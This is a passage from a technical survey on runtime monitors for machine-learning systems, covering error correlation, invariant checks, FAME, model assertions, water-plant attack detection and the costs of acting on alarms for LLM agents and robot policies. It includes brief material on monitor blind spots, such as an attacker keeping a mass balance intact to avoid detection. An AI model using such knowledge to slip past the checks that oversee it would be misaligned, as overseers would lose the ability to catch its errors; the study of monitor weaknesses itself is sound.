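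Correlations between pairs of models' errors do not show how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the comparison is a reason to count joint failures directly.

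High confidence doesn't reliably separate shared errors from correct answers either. In an exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. The test had only 46 questions, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them, so the result is weak evidence of how common this is.

Gorbett and colleagues could detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong statement. In most tests with an adjusted threshold, these cases made up a substantial part of the shared errors.

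The purity estimate is a number, so forecasts are a closer comparison than multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' numerical predictions on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. If two purity models had errors of similar size and the same correlation, a live estimate 1.5 points too high would usually come with a shadow estimate about 1.2 points too high. The gap of roughly 0.3 points would be below the monitor's 0.5-point limit. An online analyser that doesn't depend on the training records would be more likely to reveal the error than a second model trained on them.

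### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task

Another type of monitor, which needs no second answer, compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and they often judge a detector by how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether detectors that do this well also catch wrong outputs.

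They built 27 test sets by combining familiar images with three types of unfamiliar ones: images of new categories, images with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and images that an attacker had changed to mislead the network. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector, one that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others. They then counted how many errors made by two image-recognition networks this detector would have caught.

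Every output on an image from a new category is wrong by definition, but the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks, and it also raised false alarms on them, since a network can recognize a somewhat brighter picture correctly. In one example, a change in brightness lowered a network's accuracy by about 13 points, but the network still got over 80% of the images right, so more than 80% of the alarms would be false if a detector flagged every image in that set.

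Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Ranking them by errors caught gave a different order from ranking them by unfamiliar images caught, which is the usual test, so a buyer who relied on that test could choose the wrong monitor. Removing the training images that the network had misclassified raised one monitor's average detection rate from 75% to 77% of errors, while the share of its alarms that were real stayed at 68%.

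Later work suggests the same conclusion. It includes the 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues, which has some of the same authors as the earlier work, and Oda's 2026 simulations of changes in the rule that links inputs to answers.

### Why not simply use the better model?

If the shadow model is more accurate than the live one, engineers should often replace the live model with it. Sometimes they can only use it for comparison at first, because it is too slow or has not yet been approved. After the switch, the new model still needs a monitor because it also makes errors.

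The old model could become the shadow when the new one goes live, but the share of alarms that are real errors would change. Suppose the old model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the new one is wrong on 5%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.26. They disagree on 10.6% of questions, so the number of alarms is the same whichever model is live. While the old model is live, it is wrong in 74% of these disagreements. After the swap, the new model is wrong in only 26% of them.

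A majority vote among the models is not necessarily more accurate than the best single model. On Kohli's questions, the panel of nine was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member in one test and 6.5 points less accurate in another. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the disagreements contained useful information that was lost in the vote.

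That information is useful in an alarm if the person who receives the alarm has another way to find the answer. At the column, the operator can send a sample to the laboratory when the models disagree. The weaker model can help even if it is less accurate overall, as long as it is right on some of the questions that the live model gets wrong. Engineers can measure how often this happens on recorded cases before they decide whether to keep the weaker model. If it catches few of the live model's errors, they should turn it off, because its false alarms would still take up the operator's time.

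## Testing invariant checks

An invariant check tests an output against a rule and needs no second answer for comparison, so it can raise an alarm even when every available model makes the same mistake, if that mistake breaks the rule. Engineers therefore need rules that wrong outputs often break and correct outputs rarely do.

### Where the rules come from

Conservation laws give the most dependable rules. For example, the level in a water tank rises or falls with the difference between inflow and outflow. At the distillation column, measurement errors limit what the benzene balance can detect. If 50 tonnes of benzene enter the column each hour, the false purity estimate adds about 0.75 tonnes to the calculated outflow. But if the feed meter, the product meter and the feed analysis each have a typical error of 1%, the balance will usually be off by about 0.9 tonnes even when the purity estimate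 is correct. Comparing the imbalance with its average over past weeks would help, because a meter that always reads slightly high would then not hide a new change.

Other rules rely on continuity over time. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that a detector finds in one video frame, misses in the next and finds again in the third. The car was almost certainly there throughout. The changing labels in the Uber crash broke this kind of rule.

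A third type of rule requires related outputs to agree. If a laser scanner detects a vehicle ahead, the camera's detector should find one in the same place. Such a rule resembles a disagreement monitor, but it can also compare outputs from different tasks. For example, a car's planned path should match the manoeuvre it has announced.

Software can also search plant records for rules. In *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) searched a log of normal operation for statements of the form "whenever X is true, Y is also true" that held without exception. A rule found this way may describe only how the plant has run so far. At the column, a search of the old records could find that a lower temperature near the top always went with purer benzene. The model learned the same pattern, so the rule and the model would both fail on the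 new feed.

Some rules apply to the input instead. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes checks for a model that inspects photographs of welds for the carmaker Renault. The checks raise an alarm when a photograph is blurred, too dark or too bright. An independent laboratory tested them on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of distortion, the checks caught 90% to 100% of the badly distorted images, and 68% to 79% of their alarms were correct. The laboratory counted distorted images, not wrong verdicts on welds, so these figures have the same weakness as tests of detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

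For most learned components, no exact rule separates right outputs from wrong ones. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that designers generally have to monitor a surrogate, something measurable that tends to change when the model fails. For example, a monitor that doesn't know where the pedestrians are can't test whether a network has found them all, but it can test the network's confidence in those it has found.

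### Turning a sentence into a running check

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitoring system on such a surrogate and called it FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. Their rule says that a pedestrian within 30 metres, in a cone ahead of the car, must be detected with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They express rules like this in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. In their template, the rule becomes:

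G(*near* → Prop(*confidence* > 0.8))

G means "always", and the arrow means "implies". *Near* is true while the pedestrian is in the cone. Prop is true if the condition in brackets held in at least 90% of the last *W* frames, where *W* is the frame rate multiplied by the length of the window in seconds. A program can check this with a simple count:

1. For each frame with a pedestrian in the cone, record 1 if the confidence is above 0.8 and 0 if it is not.
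2. Store the result in a list of *W* places, overwriting the oldest entry.
3. Add the new entry to a running total and subtract the one it replaced.
4. Raise an alarm if the total falls below 0.9 × *W*.

At ten frames a second with a two-second window, *W* is 20 and the total must be at least 18, so the third bad frame among the last 20 triggers the alarm. With a three-second window, *W* is 30 and it takes four bad frames to trigger it. Yang and Wang do not give the length of their window, although it determines how many short lapses become alarms.

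The window also causes problems when a pedestrian first appears. If the monitor waits for 20 frames before it evaluates the network, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres, nearly the whole distance the rule covers. Using only the first few frames shortens the delay, but then a single bad frame can set off an alarm.

When the network stops detecting a pedestrian, there is no confidence score to test. The monitor has to keep a record that someone was in the cone and count each frame without a detection as 0. It cannot do this for a pedestrian the network never detected.

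### The FAME test

Yang and Wang tested the monitor on YOLOv4, an object-detection network, in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or street furniture that partly hid pedestrians. The monitor added less than 0.1% to the processing time.

In the difficult scenarios, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times without an internal warning, and FAME caught 29 of these failures (94%). In one failure, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, the car turned into low sun and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. FAME raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

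These are small samples. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scenario. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would mean up to about two false alarms an hour. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need almost 3,700 ordinary scenarios without a false alarm.

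A larger test of the same design would still have a serious flaw, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the network's output broke the rule that the monitor enforces. A monitor that calculates this rule correctly will catch every such failure and never raise a false alarm. The test therefore shows mainly that the program works, and gives little evidence about whether its alarms indicate danger. For example, the alarm about the pedestrian behind the mailbox counted as a success for FAME, although the network never stopped detecting the person and an operator might well consider the alarm a nuisance.

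In both missed failures, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, so a rule about pedestrians no longer applied. A count based only on the rule should not have included these cases, which suggests that Yang and Wang also used the simulator's record of what each object really was.

To catch such errors, they propose a further rule: if an object is truly a pedestrian, the network must not label it a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true class is known, but not on the road, where the car relies on the network to classify objects. A rule for use on the road has to refer to something the car can measure, such as motion. For example, an object labelled as a statue must not move. This rule would catch a mislabelled pedestrian who is walking but miss one who is standing still.

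Results are much worse for a monitor judged against an object detector's actual errors. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that learns warning signs from a detector's internal activity over several frames. Its false-alarm rate, apparently counted by frame, was 64% when it caught 90% of errors and 24% when it caught 50%. The gap suggests that FAME's figures may owe much to how its designers counted failures. It doesn't show that written rules are better, because the two monitors did different tasks.

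FAME's alarm identifies the broken rule in plain English, along with which signals broke it and by how much. This could speed up diagnosis, but Yang and Wang did not test it with operators, and they intended the message first for other software.

### Model assertions

Years before FAME, Kang and colleagues proposed that developers write their knowledge of a model's typical mistakes as short programs called model assertions. Each assertion takes the model's inputs and outputs and scores the severity of a suspected error. The six they tested each needed at most 60 lines of code. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion.

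| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Alarms that pointed to a model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes from a video and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is visible only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | The laser scanner and camera disagree about a vehicle | 98% |
| Heart rhythm | A diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
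| News | A face's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 100% |

The 30-second limit comes from European guidelines, which require at least that much signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

The last column gives the positive predictive value, which is far higher than in most of the calculations for the column. One likely reason is that the models made many errors. The vehicle detector was trained on still photographs but run on video, and the news recordings came from a batch already known to have problems. The figures cover only outputs that set off an alarm, so they don't show the false-alarm rate or the share of errors caught.

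The assertions found errors that a confidence test would miss. Some of the wrong vehicle detections had higher confidence scores than 94% of the detector's outputs. FAME's rule would have accepted a detection like that, but a flicker check can catch it if the vehicle vanishes in the next frame. The check requires frames that are close together in time, so Kang and colleagues left it out of their self-driving test, where the data had only two frames a second.

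### Invariants at a water-treatment plant

Invariant checks can use more physical laws in an industrial plant than they can with a camera. Feng and colleagues tested rules at a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research, and at a related water-distribution system. The treatment plant's data contain readings from its sensors, pumps and valves for every second of seven normal days and four days that included 36 types of attack, such as false sensor readings. The distribution system's data cover 14 normal days and two days with 15 types of attack.

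The researchers compared rules that engineers derived from the design with rules mined from the normal data. They produced a smaller and a larger set of mined rules by changing the false-alarm rate they would accept on two days of held-out normal data.

| Site and rules | Attack samples flagged | Normal samples flagged | Attack types detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, 38 written | 75.9% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
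| Treatment, 5,805 mined | 70.9% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 |
| Treatment, 17,737 mined | 78.8% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |
| Distribution, 22 written | 46.5% | 0.60% | 14 of 15 |
| Distribution, 3,259 mined | 41.1% | 0.02% | 14 of 15 |
| Distribution, 45,847 mined | 47.4% | 0.21% | 15 of 15 |

The written rules at the treatment plant would falsely flag about 440 samples a day, compared with 104 for the larger mined set. Consecutive flags would merge into fewer alarms. Sensor noise accounts for part of the difference. One written rule for the distribution system required a certain valve to be off when a tank's level reading was below 60. It caused 55 false flags, while the mined version, which set the limit at 59.04, caused none.

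An attack type counted as detected if the rules flagged its samples more often than normal samples, which is a lenient test. When attack samples had to be flagged five times as often as normal ones, the written rules at the treatment plant detected 15 attack types and the larger set of mined rules detected 31. The share of samples flagged also depends mostly on the long attacks. With each attack type weighted equally, the written rules flagged 30% and the mined rules 49%.

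Feng and colleagues also tried a neural network that predicted the next sensor readings and flagged large differences from the actual ones. It did worse than the rules at the treatment plant, detecting 11 of 36 attack types while flagging 0.57% of normal samples. This was partly because many attacks changed the readings only slightly at each step. The changes eventually added up to a rule violation, but no single reading differed enough from the network's prediction to be flagged.

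Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *INVARLLM*, used language models to find equations in the documents for the same two systems. A typical one relates the level in a tank to two flow meters:

rate of change of level = *c*₁ × inflow − *c*₂ × outflow

The language models proposed 80 equations for the treatment plant, and 38 passed a statistical check against its logs. The monitor then fitted *c*₁ and *c*₂ separately in each window of at least ten minutes of recent data. It raised an alarm when an equation fitted unusually badly, as happens when a window contains both normal and false readings.

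The monitor detected 29 of 36 attacks and raised no false alarms when the results were counted by attack. When they were counted by sample, it flagged only 22% of the attack data and 4.1% of the normal data, and more than half of its flags were false. Both counts describe the same 22 alarms, which lasted 21 minutes on average. Each alarm overlapped an attack, and most of the false flags came just after an attack had ended, while the monitor's window still contained some of the attack data. An operator would probably accept those flags as part of the same event, so the count by attack is closer to the burden that false alarms place on the operator.

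The missed samples are more worrying. One attack lasted over ten hours, and alarms sounded at its start and end but not in between. Once the window contained only false readings, the monitor fitted them with new values of *c*₁ and *c*₂. At the column, a check of this design might raise an alarm when the feed changed and clear it within the hour, even though the purity estimate was still wrong. The operator could then think the estimate had recovered. Keeping the alarm on until a laboratory sample confirms the estimate would prevent this.

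In both studies, an attacker falsified readings or took over equipment. At the column, only the model is wrong, so its error can't break a balance unless the model's estimate is one of the terms.

### Wrong outputs that break no rule

A rule can catch an impossible output, but not one that is possible and wrong. A purity of 99.5% is normal on most days, so only a comparison with other measurements could show that it is false. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the process can exploit this by keeping the mass balance intact while pushing the plant into an abnormal state.

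*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and then plans a path. The monitor uses a language model to check whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. The test used 100 pairs of explanation and path that people had labelled in advance, 26 of them as mismatched.

When the monitor received only the path's coordinates, it caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms on the other 74 pairs. On a bend, a car that stays in its lane can look as if it is moving sideways. After the researchers also gave the monitor the car's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

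A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, though. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. The improved monitor flagged seven of them, along with 18 safe ones, so only 28% of its alarms were for unsafe paths. A perfect check for mismatches would have done no better, because only seven of the 26 real mismatches were unsafe. The other two unsafe paths matched what the car had announced, so there was no mismatch to detect.

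The test also left out 50 further pairs whose explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that was not in the scene. Nobody would remove such explanations while a car is driving, so both kinds of error would probably be more common on the road than in the test.

With more rules, fewer wrong outputs can pass them all, but each rule adds its own false alarms. If a plant applied 38 rules to the purity estimate and each falsely flagged one correct estimate in 12,000, together they could flag up to one in 316, or about 27 a day from a single model. Feng and colleagues could use thousands of rules only because they had kept those that never failed in their training data. They warn that a log covering only part of a plant's normal operation could cause many false alarms.

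### Retraining the model changes the monitor's value

Errors that break a rule are also the easiest to find and correct. Kang and colleagues used failed assertions to generate new training labels, which raised their video detector's accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. A detector trained this way should flicker less, so the flicker check will have fewer errors to catch, and the remaining errors may be ones the check could never detect.

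In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured this effect in the CARLA simulator. They saved a car-driving neural network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same safety monitor. The monitor used hand-written rules and a laser scanner to brake when the car came too close to an obstacle to stop safely.

Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every trip with the monitor on. They allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and counted every earlier alert as false. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, so:

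crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the second version with the fifth and most trained one. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crash rate without monitor | Coverage | Crash rate with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
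| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the fifth version was safer on its own but crashed more often with the monitor. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, where this version had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. An engineer who measured the monitor's coverage on the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

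The false alarm rate barely changed. With these two versions, the monitor falsely flagged between 0.5% and 0.9% of time steps. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.7% means one false alarm every 14 seconds on average. Some of these alarms may have been useful early warnings, since every alert more than two seconds before a crash counted as false.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The cars crashed every one to three kilometres, far more often than cars on public roads do, and the simulation didn't allow the monitor's braking to cause a crash. Training also didn't always make matters worse, since the fifth version was safer than the first both with and without the monitor.

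Engineers at the column could see a similar change after they retrain the purity model on records that include cyclohexane. Most of the large errors the benzene balance could detect would disappear, while small ones would remain hidden by flow meter errors. The detection rate measured on the old model would no longer apply, so the engineers would have to measure it again on the new model's errors. If the retraining worked, those errors would be rarer, and collecting enough of them would take longer.

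## Simulation trials of whether acting on an alarm helps

Most tests of monitors measure only how well a monitor separates failures from successes. But a correct alarm may come too late to help, and the response to a false alarm may spoil a run that would have succeeded. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations could brake, so the researchers could count the crashes it prevented. In a simulator, researchers can also save the state of a run and replay it from that point with and without the response.

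### Accurate alarms that made results worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested software agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, on the same tasks with and without a monitor. When the monitor, another language model, put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On held-out data the monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a random failure higher than a random success 94% of the time. But on questions that require several facts, acting on the alarms cut one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%. Two other agents lost up to seven percentage points.

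Three rates determine the result. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without the monitor, *r* the share of those failures that the response rescues, and *s* the share of successful runs that it ruins, then:

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*s*

In a pilot test in a simulated household, one agent failed at about 89% of its tasks. The response turned about 12% of the failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures, a net gain of 4.5 percentage points by this formula. In the full test, the gain was 2.8 points. With the same two rates, an agent that failed at only 40% of its tasks would lose 29 points.

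The response to an alarm also has to suit the cause of the failure. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that monitors for coding agents mostly detected hard tasks and weak models. A score based only on how often 16 other models had failed at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the agent's own work reached about 0.62. A second attempt can fix a run that went wrong by chance, but it probably won't help if the task is beyond the agent's ability. Restarting the purity model at the column wouldn't help either, because its estimates would still be wrong for the new feed.

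A more accurate probability of failure doesn't show whether intervening will help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) replayed agents from the same point with different actions. When the failure score was above 0.7, intervening was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, and the score did not distinguish between these cases. Rescaling a monitor's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

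### The last moment when a response works

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured in *PREFAIL* how late an alarm can come and still prevent a failure. Their robot carries a box on a flat plate at full speed, and sometimes the box slides off. They replayed each run in which the box fell, adding an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the box stayed on, they tried a later stop, and if it still fell, an earlier one. They repeated this until they found the last step at which stopping saved the box. They did the same with a physical robot.

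An alarm after that step is correct but too late to be useful, and one long before it may be no better than a guess. In the simulated test, several existing detectors stopped every run, including the successful ones, when the robot had completed between 8% and 27% of the movement.

*RESCUE* compared different responses by restarting simulated robot tasks from saved points. It tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which are learned components that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policies attempted tabletop tasks 1,562 times and failed 262 times. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, and started 128,340 new runs from these saved states. In some runs the policy continued without interruption, while in others the arm first froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and pulled back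 before the policy resumed. The researchers also ran 3,000 replays as a check, and all of them reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly.

A moment counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success from there at 50% or more. The table covers the 66 failures of OpenVLA-OFT in the main test, where each run was limited to 220 steps.

| Response available | Failures with a recoverable moment | Median last recoverable step |
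|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | 64 |

Whether an alarm can prevent a failure therefore depends on how the system can respond. In 32 of the failures, neither response had a good chance of working from any saved point in the run, so even the earliest alarm could only have saved time.

The scripted recovery did not always help. With π0.5, each response on its own could recover 25 of 55 failures, but the last opportunity to recover came earlier with the script. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87.

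When the policy was left to continue, every real monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare the two times. Late alarms alone do not show that a monitor has poor timing, because the chance to recover often ended early. An alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

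### The break-even false-alarm rate

The system can stop a run, reset the robot and start again instead of trying to rescue the run. RESCUE expresses all costs in resets. For OpenVLA-OFT, a successful run of median length takes 97 steps and is assumed to cost a tenth of a reset, so one step costs *c* = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103.

A failed run that nobody stops continues to the time limit, after which the robot needs a reset and a new attempt. An alarm brings the reset forward but doesn't avoid it. If *m* is the average number of steps left when the alarm comes, the only benefit is the time saved:

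saving per detected failure = *cm*

A false alarm costs far more, because it adds a reset and a new attempt that the run would not have needed. Let *C* be the expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start, including any further failures. The interrupted run would have needed another *n* steps on average, which the system no longer pays for:

cost per false alarm = 1 + *C* − *cn*

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures that set off an alarm, and *f* the share of successful runs that do. Resetting after every alarm breaks even when total savings equal total costs:

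*pdcm* = (1 − *p*)*f*(1 + *C* − *cn*)

Solving for *f* gives the highest false-alarm rate the system can afford:

*f*\* = *pdcm* / [(1 − *p*)(1 + *C* − *cn*)]

One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.72% of runs failed, and the monitor detected 87.9% of those failures. It left an average of 87 steps unused per failed run and 54.1 per successful run, and *C* was 0.297.

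- Saving per detected failure: 0.00103 × 87 = 0.090 resets
- Cost per false alarm: 1 + 0.297 − 0.00103 × 54.1 = 1.24 resets
- Savings in 1,000 runs: 137 failures × 0.879 × 0.090 = 10.8 resets
- Affordable false alarms: 10.8 / 1.24 = 8.7, or 1.01% of the 863 successful runs

One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25% of successful runs, so in 1,000 runs it would require 78 extra resets to save 11. Resets per completed task rose by 0.084, or 28%.

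A better detector would raise the tolerable false-alarm rate only slightly. If it recognized every failure at the first step, the limit would be 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur.

### What the monitors cost

The researchers set each monitor's threshold to produce false alarms on 5% of successful runs and then measured the rate on other runs.

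| Monitor | Policy | Successful runs with a false alarm | Extra cost per completed task, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper hardly moves | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | 0.084 |
| Learned monitor | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% | 0.499 |
| Sampling disagreement | π0.5 | 2.3% | 0.024 |

The learned monitor, modelled on an earlier design called SAFE, is a network that takes the policy's internal activity as input. It separated failures from successes well, but its threshold did not transfer to the test tasks. Sampling disagreement draws eight possible actions from the policy at the same moment and measures how much they differ. Its false-alarm rate was low enough that a perfect detector with the same rate could still have been useful, but acting on its alarms gave no net benefit because it missed some failures and detected others late.

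The researchers judged 15 pairings of a monitor and a set of test runs by five standard measures of detection or timing. One measure, from *VLA-FAIL* (2026), penalizes late detection as well as errors. The measures favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 verdicts, but in all 15 pairings, acting on the alarms was no better overall than never intervening. The pairings overlap, so the 75 verdicts are not independent. A fake monitor that already knew each run's outcome did do better than never intervening, so the test was possible to pass.

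Acting on alarms helped more often when failures were common. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the learned monitor reduced the number of resets per completed task in three of six separate tests. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a test where 34% of runs failed. The 15 verdicts were stricter, because a gain counted only if it exceeded a margin of error that allowed for similarities between tasks.

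Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the test. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor showed a clear benefit in the main tests.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, had more success with a less disruptive response. A policy often plans several movements at once and carries them out without using new images. CheckVLA predicts the camera image after each movement and raises an alarm when the real image differs too much. The policy then replans the remaining movements while the robot keeps moving, so a false alarm wastes little more than some computing time.

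Across 50 simulated kitchen tasks, the complete system succeeded 36.1% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a policy that replanned about as often but at regular intervals. Part of the gain came from better repairs and a memory of earlier progress. A simpler version, which mainly changed the timing of replanning, reached 31.5%. The monitor, set to target false alarms on 5% of successful runs, detected 77.9% of failures in time.

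### How the length of a run inflates detection scores

In RESCUE, every failed run reached the 220-step limit, while successful runs stopped when the task was done. A monitor that only counted steps could therefore separate the two perfectly by the end. When the researchers limited the comparison to the early part of each run, the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects published results. They calibrated and scored a clock that used no sensors in the same way as real monitors. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. One monitor they checked was FIPER, which looks for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions.

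| Results on PushT, a simulated task | Clock | FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 100% | 98.3% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 5.9% | 55.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.971 | 0.712 |

All 198 failed runs lasted to the limit of 38 steps, and almost every successful run ended sooner. The clock scored well because its alarm came after most successful runs had finished. Such a late alarm would give an operator little time to respond and no information about what had gone wrong.

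Engineers can calculate the highest possible score for a clock before they run any monitor. An alarm at a fixed step catches the failed runs that are still going and raises false alarms on the successful ones that are still going. The best balanced accuracy is therefore:

½(1 + *D*)

Here *D* is the largest difference, at any step, between the share of successful runs and the share of failed runs that have ended. The maximum was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined. This shows how much of the monitors' scores run length could explain, but it doesn't prove that the monitors were only tracking elapsed time.

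Li and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 816 new simulated runs. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run continued for the same time and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same step. A quarter of the way through PushT, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.533, close to guessing. Another remedy is to give late alarms less credit. Scored that way, the clock did not significantly beat FIPER on any of five tasks. In a separate test of 1,248 runs, a monitor that used camera images as well as the robot's position and actions improved AUROC by only 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 the researchers had set as useful. They did not test whether acting on any of these alarms helped.

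The distillation column runs continuously, so it has no finishing time for its monitors to use. Batch processes could have the same problem as the robots if failed batches usually take longer.

### Two monitors tested without a response

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate how much of a task remains from the internal activity of π0.5. They trained a simple linear formula on successful runs, so they needed no examples of failure. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind an average successful run:

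lag = estimated share remaining − (1 − steps taken / average length)

If the estimate stays the same, the lag grows with every step, so the monitor's output depends partly on elapsed time. This is reasonable for detecting a stuck robot, but it may have contributed to the monitor's AUROC of 0.909 for whole runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues also marked by hand when each failure began, and scoring each step separately gave an AUROC of 0.788.

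The simulated test had 600 runs, half of them failures. With false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the monitor had detected no failures a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. At RESCUE's prices and run lengths, acting on alarms with this timing would help only if false alarms occurred on less than about 2.6% of successful runs, even with half of all runs failing. On a physical robot, the AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the image and may barely affect the policy's internal activity.

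*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that judges the current camera image with a predictor that estimates the risk after the next planned movements. The researchers set each part's threshold so that it would raise false alarms on 15% of successful runs. The table shows one of their tests.

| Policy | Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
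| OpenVLA | Either part | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| OpenVLA | Both parts | 41 of 75 | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| π0 | Either part | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| π0 | Both parts | 38 of 60 | 1 of 90 (1%) |

The same target led to very different false-alarm rates for the two policies, so engineers need to measure the rate for the policy they plan to use. ReAP normally uses the "either" rule. Averaged over several thresholds, its alarms preceded the start of the failure by about 8% of a run with OpenVLA and 5% with π0. Those averages leave out missed failures and rely on a language model's estimate of when each failure began.

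Run length may have affected ReAP's scores too. In another set of runs on the same group of tasks, Li and colleagues found that all of the failed runs and none of the successful ones reached the time limit. ReAP's main comparison did not include a clock. The researchers also recorded ReAP's alarms on a physical robot but let every run continue, so they could not tell whether acting on an alarm would have helped.

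### When a missed failure costs more than a reset

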